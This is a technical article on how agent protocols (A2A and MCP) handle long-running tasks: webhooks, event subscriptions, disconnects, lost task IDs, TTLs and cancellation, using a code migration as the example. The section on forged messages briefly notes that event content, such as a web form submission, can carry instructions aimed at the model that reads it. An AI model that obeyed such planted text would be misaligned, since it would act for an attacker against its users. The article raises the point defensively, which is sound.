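The client can also register a webhook. A2A calls the registration a push notification configuration, and in Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* each configuration belongs to one task. The client can create, read, list and delete configurations with separate calls.

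Streaming and push are both optional. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, an agent declares support for each with its own flag. A client should therefore check the flags before it starts a job and goes idle.

### A webhook delivery, step by step

Suppose that the specialist agent has accepted the migration as an A2A task. A program in the company's cloud, acting as the client, registers an address for updates:

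```http
POST /tasks/task-7c41/pushNotificationConfigs HTTP/1.1
Host: migrations.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <client's access token>
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0

{
  "url": "https://agents.example.net/a2a/updates",
  "token": "<long random string>",
  "authentication": {
    "scheme": "Bearer",
    "credentials": "<secret for calls to this address>"
  }
}
```

The `Bearer` secret in the header proves to the specialist agent that the client may register a webhook for this task. The agent will present the `Bearer` secret in the body when it calls back. Svix, which sells webhook software, says in *How A2A push notifications work* that only the webhook address is mandatory. The client can attach the webhook settings to its first message or add them later.

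When the migration finishes, the specialist agent sends this request to the address:

```http
POST /a2a/updates HTTP/1.1
Host: agents.example.net
Authorization: Bearer <secret for calls to this address>
X-A2A-Notification-Token: <long random string>
Content-Type: application/a2a+json

{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-7c41",
    "contextId": "ctx-storefront",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED",
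      "timestamp": "2026-09-08T17:05:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The receiving program then does the following:

1. It checks both secrets and rejects the request if either is wrong.
2. It looks up `task-7c41` in its own records to confirm that it is waiting for this task.
3. It saves the message and replies with a success code. A receiver that did slow work first might exceed the sender's time limit, and the sender would deliver the message again.
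4. It calls `GetTask` to confirm the state and collect the artifacts.
5. It wakes the developer's agent or sends the developer a notification.

A secret in a header can leak, for example if a proxy logs headers, and anyone who finds it can send false updates. A signature is safer because the message never contains the secret.

### MCP's notification stream

MCP has two ways to push updates. The core protocol has included one of them, `subscriptions/listen`, since July 2026. It is a request whose response stream stays open until the client cancels it. The client lists the kinds of notification it wants, and the server must not send any others. According to *Notification Subscriptions* in the MCP Ruby SDK, the server first confirms which kinds it will deliver, then labels every notification with the subscription's ID.

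A server that supports the Tasks extension can send status changes down this stream, so the host can detect the `payments` question without waiting for its next poll. Progress notifications instead stay on the response stream of the request they describe, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog for July 2026.

Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions* module for Python describes each event on this stream as meaning "this changed, refetch if you care". The notifications aren't a permanent record. If the connection drops, the Python client raises a `SubscriptionLost` error but doesn't reopen the stream or replay what it missed. The application has to subscribe again and fetch the current state. For a task, one `tasks/get` request is enough to fetch that state.

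Losing this stream therefore only delays updates to the developer, whereas losing the response stream of an ordinary call can mean losing the whole result. But the stream can't reach a sleeping laptop, and library support is limited. The Python SDK's `listen` function has options for changes to tools, prompts and resources but none for tasks, and the task packages for C# and FastMCP only poll.

### The Events extension

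The other route is the Events extension, SEP-3415, which lets a client subscribe to events in the systems behind a server. These can include a build that failed after a colleague's commit or a change that someone made by hand, whereas a task reports only on a call that the client made.

The Model Context Protocol index of proposals lists SEP-3415 as Final, with a creation date of 5 October 2026. It was still a draft on 30 October (Shapiro, 2026, *The dream of real-time MCP (and what stands in the way)*), and most clients that support Events were built against the draft, according to the Model Context Protocol support matrix. The Final status applies to the proposal and doesn't make the extension Stable. That requires another proposal, a conformance test and two independent implementations that work together (Model Context Protocol, *MCP Extensions*).

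The design goes back to a sketch from April 2026 by pja-ant (2026), in *Add Events design sketch proposal*, which already had three ways to deliver events:

- Poll: the client regularly asks for new events and gives a cursor, a marker for the last event it received.
- Push: the client opens a stream and the server sends events as they happen.
- Webhook: the client registers an address and the server sends events there.

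Shapiro works at Sanity, whose software lets several people edit web content together. Sanity's existing systems fit all three modes. An agent that has been offline can poll the edit history to catch up, a live feed can supply the stream, and Sanity can already send webhooks when a document changes. With the stream, an agent restocking an online shop could notice that a person had begun editing a product and wait for them to finish. If the agent learned of changes only on its next tool call, it might overwrite the person's edits.

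In all three modes, ordinary code watches for the events. According to the review of pja-ant's sketch, the model runs only when it has something to handle.

#### Subscribing by webhook

Smithery, a company that connects agents to MCP servers, implemented the webhook part of the draft. The client calls `events/list` to see which events a server offers, then calls `events/subscribe` with an address and a secret. The server sends events directly to that address, without passing them through Smithery. For the migration, the headers of a delivery could look like this:

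```http
POST /mcp-events HTTP/1.1
Host: agents.example.net
Content-Type: application/json
X-MCP-Subscription-Id: sub_91ac
webhook-id: evt_5d20
webhook-timestamp: 1788887100
webhook-signature: v1,<signature>
```

The server creates the signature by joining the event's ID, the timestamp and the body, and running the result through HMAC-SHA256 with the shared secret. HMAC is a standard way to compute a short code from a message and a secret. The receiver does the same calculation and compares the two codes. If anyone has altered the body, or signed it with a different secret, the codes won't match. Because the signature covers the timestamp, the receiver can also reject an old message that an attacker resends.

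Webhook subscriptions expire. In Smithery's version, the client has to call `events/subscribe` again before the server's `refreshBefore` time, and it can replace the secret when it does. If a client disappears without unsubscribing, the server stops sending when the subscription expires.

This rule can defeat the purpose of a webhook. Suppose the developer's laptop creates a one-hour subscription and goes to sleep before renewing it. The receiving service is still running, but nothing renews the subscription, so the server stops sending events long before the migration ends. To prevent this, either the service has to renew the subscription itself or the subscription has to last longer than the job.

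#### Which hosts can receive events

The Model Context Protocol matrix separates clients that accept only webhooks from those that support all three delivery modes. OpenAI's *MCP Events* explains to server developers how to add subscriptions and webhook delivery. Shapiro reports that ChatGPT accepted webhooks in certain chats on the web and in the desktop app, if the user had selected its cloud option. His team used webhooks to have ChatGPT monitor a shop's prices and update its recommendations when an outfit went over budget.

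Shapiro's team found no client that worked for streaming without changes, so they added support to Pi, an open-source agent program. Some servers were ready before the hosts. The cloud data company Upstash supported both Tasks and Events by 19 October, according to *Upstash ships MCP Tasks and Events before the clients support them* (2026).

### Lost, repeated and late messages

A webhook message can fail to arrive if the receiver is down, or if the server crashes after updating the task but before sending the message. The usual remedy is at-least-once delivery, in which the server keeps sending the message until the receiver acknowledges it. pja-ant's sketch included this rule.

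Under this rule, the server sends the same message again if the acknowledgement gets lost, and a receiver that doesn't check for duplicates could deploy the migrated code twice. The receiver can avoid this by storing each event's ID and ignoring any it has already handled. In *How we built webhooks (the second time)*, Allam (2026) describes the requirements at Trigger.dev, a platform for running agents. Once the platform accepts a delivery, a crash or database outage must not lose it, and a sender's retries must not start the same run twice.

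A server can lose subscriptions as well as messages. In the April sketch, webhook subscriptions were lost when the server restarted. The client would restore them at its next refresh and could use its cursor to request the events it had missed. Smithery's version can't replay missed events, because each subscription starts from the present. If the migration finished between a restart and the next refresh, a client that relied only on Smithery's webhooks would never receive the completion event.

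Retries can also put messages out of order, so that `working` arrives after `completed`. A receiver can compare timestamps and refuse to move a task out of a final state. The charter of the Model Context Protocol working group on tasks and events includes ordering guarantees that hold across every transport.

For tasks, the receiver can avoid most of these problems more simply by treating every message as a signal to call `tasks/get` and acting only on the reply. A repeated message then causes one extra request, the order of messages no longer matters, and an occasional poll picks up any update whose message was lost. This doesn't help with events that have no stored state, such as a partial result that the server sends once and then discards.

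### Forged messages and misused addresses

An attacker who could forge a message saying the migration had finished might cause an agent to deploy half-rewritten code. Signatures prevent this if the receiver checks them and keeps the signing secret safe. Checking the task's status on the server before acting on the message adds protection, because the attacker would also have to change the server's record.

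A valid signature shows which server sent an event but not who wrote the text inside it. Anyone who visits a Netlify site can fill in a form, and the submission could contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it. Hosts therefore need to treat event content with the same suspicion as tool results, especially when an event starts an agent while nobody is watching.

Webhooks also create a risk for the server. Because the server sends requests to an address the client chooses, a malicious client can register one inside the server's own network that it couldn't reach from outside. This attack is called server-side request forgery. The client could also flood a stranger's website with traffic by creating thousands of subscriptions that point to it.

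A server can reduce these risks by accepting only HTTPS addresses and refusing any that lead to a private network. It has to repeat the check at delivery, because a domain's owner can point it somewhere else after the client registers the callback. Before sending events, the server can send a random value to the address and wait for the receiver to return it, which shows that the receiver agreed to take part. The April sketch did not specify how to check that a client controls its callback address, but a later draft covered endpoint verification, according to Smithery.

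These are standard defences for webhooks, but they are extra work for every server developer. A server that only answers polls doesn't need them, since it never sends requests to addresses chosen by clients.

### Clients without a public address

Most laptops and phones can't receive a webhook. They sit behind a home router or a company firewall that blocks incoming requests, and their addresses change as they move between networks.

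One solution is a gateway with a public address. Svix's *mcp vs webhooks* describes a pattern in which the gateway receives and verifies events, and an MCP server on the user's machine polls it for them. This brings back polling, but the laptop has to poll only one place because the gateway can collect events from many services. The gateway also keeps the events while the laptop is asleep. The drawback is that someone has to run another service, which can read whatever the events contain.

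*RFC 8936*, an earlier standard, also lets recipients poll for security events, so they only need to be able to make outgoing requests. MCP's Events extension likewise has poll and stream modes, which work behind a firewall because the client opens the connection. Polling is therefore often the only practical choice for a developer working alone on a laptop, while a company whose agents already run in the cloud can use webhooks with little extra infrastructure.

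### Sending partial results from a running task

A message that a task has finished comes too late for an agent that needs the early failures from a long test run. Under the July 2026 Tasks extension, the only information about unfinished work is the text in `statusMessage`. In May 2026, Chang, writing as LucaButBoring (2026) in *Draft*, proposed linking tasks to events to fill this gap. When creating a task, a server could name an event stream belonging to that task. The client would subscribe and pass each result to the model while the work continued.

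A reviewer objected that this combined two separate needs, arguing that clients should be able to get partial results by polling and that push should only deliver them sooner. Events can also get lost, whereas a client can always reread a task's current state. Chang replied that a host needs only the current state, but the model has to see how the work develops.

The reviewer's approach is safer for the test run. If the server stores each failure and uses events only to announce it, a client that misses an announcement or a colleague who starts watching halfway through can still find the failure later.

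Reviewers also found that a client could miss the result of the first test stage if that stage finished before the client subscribed, because a subscription without a cursor begins with the latest event. Chang changed the draft so that the server supplies a cursor when it creates the task.

Another commenter wanted a rule against using events to request input a task needs. Nobody has to answer an event, so a server that requested database approval this way could wait forever. The Tasks extension already handles such requests with `input_required` and `tasks/update`.

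### Several mechanisms for unfinished work

The November roadmap names Tasks, `subscriptions/listen` and progress notifications as concepts that grew up in different working groups. The Model Context Protocol maintainers see a risk of "three answers to 'the server isn't done yet'" that have no common lifecycle, cancellation model or way of reporting errors. The differences already show in what happens when a client stops each one:

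| Mechanism | How the client stops it | Effect on the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Open call over HTTP, with progress notifications | Closes the response stream | The server must treat this as a cancellation |
| Task | Sends `tasks/cancel` | The server acknowledges the request but may continue |
| `subscriptions/listen` | Closes the stream | None; the updates stop |
| Events webhook | Unsubscribes or lets the subscription expire | None; the updates stop |

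Closing a stream can therefore either cancel the migration or only stop updates about it. A host that closes all its connections when the developer exits would cancel work running as an open call but not work running as a task. The developer may not know whether the migration is an open call or a task, because under the 2026 rules the server decides whether to create a task.

A2A avoids some of this confusion by attaching polling, streaming and webhooks to the same task. They all report the same states, and `CancelTask` works the same way whichever one the client uses. MCP can't copy this completely, because many of its events, such as a colleague's edit, don't belong to any task. But for task updates, it could use the task's own states and cancel request in every delivery mode.

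The maintainers plan to review how these features fit together and to do further work on webhooks and other push channels. They aim to release the next version of the protocol on 30 March 2027, but according to the roadmap, any of this work could change or slip.

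## What happens to the work and its result when the connection drops

The developer closes the laptop forty minutes into the migration, when the server has finished one repository and is halfway through rewriting another. What happens to the work and its result depends on how the client started the job and which revision of MCP the client and server use.

| How the migration runs | Does the work continue? | Can the client recover the result? | Can the job run twice by accident? |
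|---|---|---|---|
| Open HTTP call, November 2025 rules | It should | Only if the server stored its messages | Yes, if the client can't resume and calls again |
| Open HTTP call, July 2026 rules | No, if the server stops as it should | No | Yes, if the client calls again before the first run stops |
| Local stdio server | It pauses, and ends if the host quits | Yes, after the laptop wakes | Only if the call times out and the client repeats it |
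| Start and status tools | Yes | Yes, with the job ID | Yes, if the first reply gets lost or the model starts a new job |
| Task, either revision | Yes | Yes, with the task ID, until the server discards the task | Yes, if the first reply gets lost |
| Task with a webhook to an always-on service | Yes | Yes, and the service can collect it overnight | As for any task |

When the lid closes, the laptop often goes to sleep without ending its connections, so the server may not detect the loss until its own messages go unacknowledged, which can take minutes. A gateway between the laptop and the server may keep its connection to the server open for longer. The migration can therefore change more files before either revision's rule takes effect.

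### Resuming a broken stream under the 2025 rules

MCP's first HTTP transport could not resume a broken stream. In March 2025 the maintainer jspahrsummers (2025), in *[RFC] Replace HTTP+SSE with new "Streamable HTTP" transport*, proposed a replacement partly for this reason. The proposal's to-do list included "Make cancellation explicit", and jspahrsummers titled one edit "Disconnection shouldn't be cancellation".

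The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol kept the rule that servers should not interpret a disconnect as a cancellation, because a connection could fail at any time (*Transports*, 2025). To cancel, a client was supposed to send a separate message.

A server could also put an ID on every message in a response stream. If the laptop woke in the evening, the client could send the last ID it had received:

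```http
GET /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: migrations.example.com
Accept: text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
MCP-Session-Id: 1868a90c
Last-Event-ID: call-12:57
```

The server could then replay everything it had sent on that stream after message 57, including the final result. The developer would get the full answer from an ordinary tool call, without using a task.

Resuming after a dropped connection worked only if the server had saved the messages. The Model Context Protocol SDK for Python defines an interface for such a store, with one method to save each message and another to replay those after a given ID, but leaves the storage to the server's developer. The protocol set no minimum time for keeping messages and let a server end a session at any time. Message IDs only had to be unique within a session, so a laptop reopened the next morning might have nothing to resume.

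In October, *Support SSE polling via server-side disconnect* (Hefner, 2025) proposed letting the server disconnect on purpose. Until then, a server was not supposed to close a stream before sending the result, so it had to hold the connection open for the full three hours. Under the proposal, it could send a message ID, tell the client how long to wait, and disconnect. The client would then reconnect after that time, just as it would after a network failure. The November revision adopted the idea, so MCP gained two forms of polling at once, one for a stream of stored messages and one for a task.

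### Why a disconnect became a cancellation

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol reversed the rule for HTTP. Its transport rules now require a server to treat a closed response stream as cancellation of that request. The server should stop the work as soon as practical and must not send anything more for that request. The protocol's cancellation rules apply this to any client disconnect, which would include a client waiting for a single JSON reply. With stdio, the client still has to send a cancellation message, because all requests share one channel.

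*Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025), the proposal that removed resumption, argues that a disconnect is now "unambiguous" because each request has its own response stream. It also points out that a server can't resume a stream without keeping state for each request after the connection fails, which conflicts with a stateless protocol. Work that has to survive a disconnect must use tasks.

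The first argument is limited because a disconnect shows which request lost its client, but not why. The developer may have pressed a stop button or lost signal when their train entered a tunnel. The second argument is stronger because the copy of the server that receives the reconnection may not be the one doing the work, so resumption requires a store that all copies share. Operators whose tools answer in seconds gain little from resumption.

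Once resumption is removed, cancelling on disconnect also makes sense for tools that only return information, because the server would be producing an answer nobody can collect. But the migration is valuable mainly because it changes the repositories, and those changes would still be useful if the closing message never arrived.

If the connection drops during a request, the client must send the request again under a new request ID, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Any working server can handle later requests. Kurtis Van Gent, who sponsored the proposal, argued in an article from the Agentic AI Foundation that stateless requests let whole regions fail and recover without losing work, but this is true only of those later requests.

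noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* identifies the cost as repeated work, especially for long calls and on mobile networks. A simple model shows how quickly this cost grows. Suppose that connections fail at random, *m* hours apart on average, and that each failure forces a job of *T* hours to start again from the beginning. The average time to finish is then *m*(e^(*T*/*m*) − 1).

| Average time between failures | Four-minute test run | Three-hour migration |
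|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 4.0 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| 3 hours | 4.0 minutes | 5.2 hours |
| 1 hour | 4.1 minutes | 19 hours |

The new rule has almost no effect on the test run, even on a poor connection. It sets the migration back badly unless the tool can recognise and skip the repositories it has already finished. The figures also apply only if the client calls again immediately, which a sleeping laptop can't do.

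Tasks avoid this cost, as long as the host supports them and the server chooses to create one.

### Work that should stop when nobody is connected

Some supervisors will prefer the new rule, such as a security team that doesn't want agents to change code unless someone's host is running. Under the 2025 rules, the migration was supposed to continue if the laptop lost power, even though the client that could have cancelled it was off. Under the 2026 rules, losing the client is enough to cancel the call. Operators also have fewer abandoned jobs to find and shut down.

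A connection is a crude form of supervision, though, because it shows only that the client is running, not that anyone is watching. The migration continues unsupervised if the developer leaves the laptop open overnight. A two-second network fault can also cancel a job that the developer is following closely. Cancellation may also leave a repository half rewritten, so a tool that runs this way should make its changes on a separate branch. If the server has turned the call into a task, closing the laptop doesn't cancel it.

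A server could offer better control by stopping a task when no client has polled it for, say, 15 minutes. The task would then continue through short network faults but still stop if the user closed their laptop. MCP has no standard setting for this, but a server can adopt it as its own policy.

### Calling again without knowing what happened

After a failed call, the client doesn't know how much of the work the server did. In slides for a 2026 MCP developer summit, Munjal describes a timeout as an unknown outcome, not a failure, because the server may have crashed after making a change but before replying. Munjal also counts five layers of software that may each retry on their own. If every layer made two attempts, one request could reach the tool 32 times.

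Repeating a call is safe if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Fetching a weather forecast is idempotent, but making a payment normally isn't. MCP leaves idempotency to the server's developers. The US National Security Agency writes in its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP" (quoted in TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*).

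A common way to avoid repeating work when a client retries is an idempotency key, a random string that the client attaches to the first attempt and to every retry. If the server has already seen the key, it returns the earlier outcome instead of starting again. In MCP, the request ID can't serve as this key because a repeated call must have a new ID.

In March 2026, after discussions in a financial services working group, MarlzRana submitted a rough version of an idempotency key for the Python SDK (*wip*, 2026). A reviewer closed it the same day because the protocol had no field for the key. The maintainers had postponed these keys in November 2025, while working on tasks, and assigned them to the transport working group, but nobody had filed a proposal by March. The July changelog doesn't list one either.

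A server's developer can solve the problem inside the tool. For example, `migrate_project` could take a key as an ordinary argument, or it could check whether a migration of `storefront` is already running and refuse to start another. The check works even if the client's developers never considered retries.

### When the task ID never arrives

A task survives if the user closes their laptop and the connection drops, but the client needs the task ID to find it again. The Model Context Protocol extension recommends that clients save task IDs to durable storage so that they can resume polling after a crash. If a library hides the polling from the application, the library has to save the ID.

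Saving the ID doesn't help if it never reaches the client:

1. The client calls `migrate_project`.
2. The server creates a task and starts the migration.
3. The server replies with the task ID.
4. The connection fails before the reply reaches the client.

The task must already exist by the third step, because the July 2026 rules forbid the server from sending the task's ID until a client can use it. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) does not discuss what a client should do if the ID is lost.

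The disconnect cancels the original request, but the rules don't specify whether it also cancels the task, which has its own cancel method. The server may not detect the failure if it successfully passed the reply to the network just before the client disappeared.

Connections should rarely drop during the exchange that returns a task's ID. If connections fail every three hours on average and the exchange takes one second, the chance of a failure during it is about 1 in 10,800, compared with 63% during a call held open for three hours. Tasks are a great improvement for any one developer, but a service that creates 10,000 of them a day could still lose about one ID a day.

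TinyFish's *MCP's new Tasks primitive formalizes the handoff problem* describes the same gap in the November 2025 version, where a client that lost the first reply couldn't retry without risking a duplicate. As a partial remedy, if the server supported `tasks/list`, the client could look for a task created around the time of its request. But the Model Context Protocol task record had no field for the tool's name or arguments, so a client with several recent jobs might have had to guess which one was the migration.

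The redesign removed `tasks/list`, and a client needs a task's ID to read, update or cancel it, or to subscribe to its status. The rules don't spell out the consequences of losing the ID, but they imply that a client without it can't reach the migration through the extension. If the server stops to ask for approval of the `payments` changes, nobody can answer. If the client calls the tool again, a second migration may start on the same repositories.

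The developer would have to find the first migration some other way, such as through the dashboard of an outside job system. If the server can identify the caller, it can also offer an ordinary tool that lists the caller's migrations.

### Task IDs made by the client

The October 2025 draft had the client create the task ID. In that Model Context Protocol proposal, Bansal and Chang gave safe retries as the main benefit. The client could save the ID before sending the call and, if no reply came, send the call again with the same ID. If the first attempt had created the task, the server would reject the second:

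```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 32,
  "error": {
    "code": -32602,
    "message": "Task ID already exists: b7c1e0d4-52f6-4a39-9e1b-6d0f8a23c975"
  }
}
```

The client would then know that the migration existed and could start polling it. Bansal and Chang warned that if the server made the IDs, a client that never received the reply would not know whether the task existed and could not safely retry.

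But the draft did not guarantee this protection. Bansal and Chang assumed that the server would check for duplicate IDs, but their rules made the check optional. A server that skipped it could have started a second migration under the same ID.

Client-generated IDs also create work for servers that wrap another job system. For a job in AWS Step Functions, the server would have to store which client ID belongs to which execution and look it up for every status request. Bansal and Chang thought this added little to the work of connecting such a system.

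The released version had the server create the IDs, and the redesign kept this. The server can make sure every ID is unique and hard to guess without relying on each client's random number generator. Under the draft, an attacker could also have submitted likely IDs and learned from the duplicate errors which ones were in use.

MCP could combine both benefits by having the server create the task ID and the client send an idempotency key with the call. If the reply got lost, the client would repeat the call with the same key and receive the existing task's ID.

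### How long the server keeps a task

In both released versions of tasks, the time to live (TTL) runs from when the server creates the task. If the migration starts at 14:00 with a TTL of one hour, the server may discard the task at any time from 15:00, although the migration won't finish until 17:00. If the server does discard it, the client's next poll returns an error while the work may still be running. The error has the same code as one for a task that never existed, so only the message text can distinguish the two cases.

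Under the July 2026 rules, the server may also mark an expired task as `failed` before deleting it. A script that automatically restarts failed tasks could then start a second migration alongside the first.

The server can keep a task from expiring too early by extending its TTL during the job. In the 2026 extension, the client can no longer request a TTL, so it depends on the server to choose a suitable value. A client that wakes after the last TTL it received has expired should still poll once, because the server may have extended it.

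The TTL has to cover the running time, any time spent waiting for input, and the time until someone collects the result. If the developer reopens the laptop at 9:00 the next morning, the TTL must be at least 19 hours. If the migration started on a Friday and the developer returns at 9:00 on Monday, the TTL must be at least 67 hours, so the 24 hours in the earlier examples would be too short.

The TTL also keeps running while the server waits for an answer from the developer. If the server needs approval for `payments` just as the laptop closes at 14:40, the migration waits until the developer answers at 9:00 the next day. It then runs for another 2 hours and 20 minutes and finishes at 11:20. With a 24-hour TTL, the developer has 2 hours and 40 minutes left to collect the result.

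The October 2025 draft counted the retention time from the end of the task, which suited slow jobs better. A client could request 16 hours to collect the result, however long the migration took. But a task that never ended would never expire. Counting from creation gives the server a fixed time after which it may clean up, even if the job has hung.

### The task ID as a password

An open call leaves no task record that someone else could read later, but a task may keep its result for hours or days. The migration's result could name the company's repositories and describe the failing tests.

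The extension allows servers to use task IDs as bearer tokens, credentials that work for whoever holds them. If a server checks only the task ID, anyone who has the ID can read the result. Under the July 2026 rules, they could also cancel the migration or use `tasks/update` to approve the database changes.

Such an ID has to be impossible to guess. If a server used random six-digit numbers, an attacker sending 100 requests a second could try all million of them in 2 hours and 47 minutes, before the migration finished. A standard random identifier like those in the examples has 122 random bits, so trying every value at a million guesses a second would take about 10²³ years.

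Attackers may be able to read a task ID from a log instead of guessing it. Over HTTP, every task request has the task ID in its `Mcp-Name` header. If a gateway logs request headers, it will record the ID about 180 times during a three-hour migration polled once a minute. Anyone with access to the log could then use the ID until the server discarded the task.

A server can prevent this by checking the caller's identity as well as the task ID. The November 2025 rules required servers to tie each task to the caller's authorisation where one existed. Servers without authorisation had to use unguessable IDs and were told to consider shorter TTLs. Chang and McCaffrey's proposal likewise requires an authorisation check on every task request. As of June 2026, the security section of the extension's specification did not repeat that requirement, so a developer who read only the specification could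 have relied on the ID alone.

A longer TTL gives the developer more time to collect the result, but if the server doesn't check authorisation, it also gives anyone who has found the ID more time to use it. Checking authorisation lets the server keep the migration's result over a weekend at much lower risk.

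## Whether a cancel request stops the work

A task that survives a closed laptop also continues after the developer has changed their mind, unless someone cancels it. A host's stop button can stand for five separate events:

1. The client sends a cancel request.
2. The server receives it.
3. The server acknowledges it.
4. The work ends, including any part that runs on other servers.
5. Someone undoes the changes already made.

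Any of these can happen without the next. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show when a user has requested cancellation. When the developer presses the button, the host can confirm only that the request was made. If the label changes straight to "Cancelled", the developer may assume that the work has ended too.

### Ordinary calls

In the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, either side could cancel a request by sending a notification:

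```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/cancelled",
  "params": {
    "requestId": 12,
    "reason": "Developer pressed stop"
  }
}
```

The receiver of a cancel notification should stop the work, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore the notification if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished, or can't cancel that kind of work. Notifications get no reply, so the client doesn't learn which of these happened. If a response to the original request arrives later, the client should ignore it, even though it may be the only record of what the server changed.

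Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, only clients can cancel ordinary calls. Over HTTP they do this by closing the response stream, but the protocol still only recommends that the server stop the work. The client can't give a reason this way, and the server can no longer use the stream to report how far it got.

How quickly the work ends depends on the tool's code. The Model Context Protocol SDK for Ruby gives a running tool a cancellation token, an object the tool has to keep checking so that it can exit early. The SDK doesn't forcibly end the tool. Suppose the migration tool takes half an hour per repository. If it checks the token only between repositories, it will detect a cancel request 15 minutes late on average. Checking after every file would cut the delay to ten seconds at most, if the tool rewrites a file every ten seconds.

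### Cancelling a task

In their October 2025 Model Context Protocol proposal, Bansal and Chang used the same notification to cancel tasks. The server was supposed to mark the task `cancelled` immediately and stop all processing as quickly as it could. It would also ignore any answers it was still waiting for, so an approval that arrived after the cancel request would have no effect. The client was supposed to keep polling until the status changed. If it didn't change within a reasonable time, the client could assume the server had not processed the cancel request.

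The released version replaced the notification with a `tasks/cancel` request. Servers could choose whether to support it and declared their choice in advance. Under the November 2025 rules of the Model Context Protocol, the server should try to stop the work. Whether or not it succeeded, it had to mark the task `cancelled` before replying, and the task had to keep that status even if the work later finished.

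A server that couldn't interrupt the migration would therefore have to report it as `cancelled` while still rewriting the remaining repositories, and the client couldn't tell from further polling that the work was continuing. However, Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskResult*, in the C# SDK documentation, describes the `Cancelled` status as indicating a successful cancellation. The server could also delete a cancelled task immediately, so the rules advised clients to fetch any information they needed before cancelling.

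The July 2026 extension keeps the method but changes the reply. The client sends:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 131,
  "method": "tasks/cancel",
  "params": {
    "taskId": "3f9a6c1e-8d27-4b50-a6e3-71c4d90b2f18"
  }
}
```

The server answers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 131,
  "result": { "resultType": "complete" }
}
```

In the reply to a cancel request, as in a `tasks/get` reply, `complete` describes the reply, not the job. The server has accepted the request, but the Model Context Protocol extension does not require it to stop the work. The task may stay in `working` and may still end as `completed` or `failed`. As soon as the client sends the request, it may delete everything it knows about the task without polling again.

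A2A's `CancelTask` asks the agent to try to cancel a task, but the A2A specification doesn't guarantee success, because the task may have already ended or reached a stage that doesn't support cancellation. The agent returns the updated task, or a `TaskNotCancelableError` if the task can't be cancelled. Repeating the request is safe under the specification, but if the agent has already cancelled and deleted the task, the second request may return a "not found" error, which a developer could mistake for a failed cancellation.

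| Rules | Server's reply | Must the work stop? | If the work finishes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call, November 2025 | None | It should, with exceptions | The client should ignore the result |
| Ordinary HTTP call, July 2026 | None; the client has closed the stream | It should | The server can't deliver the result |
| Task, October 2025 draft | None; the client polls | It should, as quickly as possible | The task stays `cancelled` if the server has marked it so |
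| Task, November 2025 | The task, marked `cancelled` | The server should try | The task stays `cancelled` |
| Task, July 2026 | Empty acknowledgement | No | The task can end as `completed`, but the client has to poll to find out |
| A2A 1.0 | The updated task | The agent attempts it | The client can check with `GetTask` |

None of these rules guarantees that the work stops, and none covers undoing work already done. Only the July 2026 extension and A2A require the server to reply to a cancel request without also requiring it to mark the task as cancelled.

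### The case for acknowledging without stopping

Chang and McCaffrey write that a cancel request "is a signal, not a state query" and argue that cancellation is often asynchronous. The program that receives the request may only pass it to a separate worker, which controls whether and when the work stops. Under the 2025 rules, the server had to look up the task and return its state even though the worker had not yet reacted, so the reply usually added nothing to what the next `tasks/get` would show.

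The change also lets a server leave the migration in `working` until the worker has stopped, and only then mark it `cancelled`. The 2025 rules did not allow this. Although the new version is worded more weakly, its `cancelled` status can therefore be better evidence that the work has stopped.

Requiring the server to stop at once would also damage data in some cases. If the server is halfway through changing a database table, finishing or reversing that change is safer than abandoning it.

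Letting the client stop tracking the task is harder to defend, because a colleague who plans to repair a repository by hand needs to know whether the server is still writing to it. Chang and McCaffrey argue that delayed updates are acceptable for cancellation because the client's behaviour doesn't depend on the outcome, which is true of a client that only needs to stop waiting. If the worker takes another 15 minutes to stop, confirming that it has stopped takes about 15 status requests at the migration's one-minute interval.

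Google's interface for long-running operations also doesn't guarantee that a cancel request will stop the work. According to Google Cloud's *Method* reference for cancelling operations in its AlloyDB database service, the server makes a best effort to cancel the operation, and the client can then check whether it was cancelled or finished anyway. A cancelled operation stays on record with an error code marking it as cancelled. If a service doesn't support cancellation, it returns `UNIMPLEMENTED`.

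A client of the 2026 MCP extension gets no equivalent of that last error. A server must acknowledge every valid cancel request even if it never stops any task, and it can no longer use a setting to declare this in advance, as it could in 2025. The developer can find out that cancel requests have no effect only by seeing the task continue.

Under the defence company Anduril's *CancelTask* rules, an agent that can't cancel a task must attach an error with the code `ERROR_CODE_REJECTED` and a message explaining why. MCP could add a similar refusal without forcing any server to stop unsafely. The refusal would not have to be in the immediate acknowledgement, since the worker could add it to the task record later.

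### Stopping the migration partway

Suppose the migration started at 14:00 and the developer presses stop at 15:00. The server has finished `accounts` and `catalogue`. In `payments`, it has rewritten 60 of 120 files and changed two of the three database tables the developer approved. It has also started a long performance test of `catalogue` on a separate test server, and that test is still running.

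Like every task request over HTTP, the cancel request needs the task ID in its `Mcp-Name` header. It must also declare support for the Tasks extension, or the server will reject it. A host does both automatically, but someone writing a quick script to stop the job could easily leave one out.

The server acknowledges the request a second later. If the host now shows "Cancelled" and deletes the task ID, the developer can't see what happens next. A tool that checks for cancellation only between repositories will keep working on `payments`, and may change the third table, before it stops. If it needs approval for a fourth table, it will set the task to `input_required` and wait. The client has stopped polling, so the approval request goes unanswered and `payments` stays half migrated.

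A better host would show "Stopping" and keep polling. A well-built server would finish or reverse the table change it was making, stop rewriting files, deal with the test server, and then return this record:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 138,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "taskId": "3f9a6c1e-8d27-4b50-a6e3-71c4d90b2f18",
    "status": "cancelled",
    "statusMessage": "Stopped. Migrated: accounts, catalogue. Partial: payments (61 of 120 files, 2 of 3 tables). Performance test stopped.",
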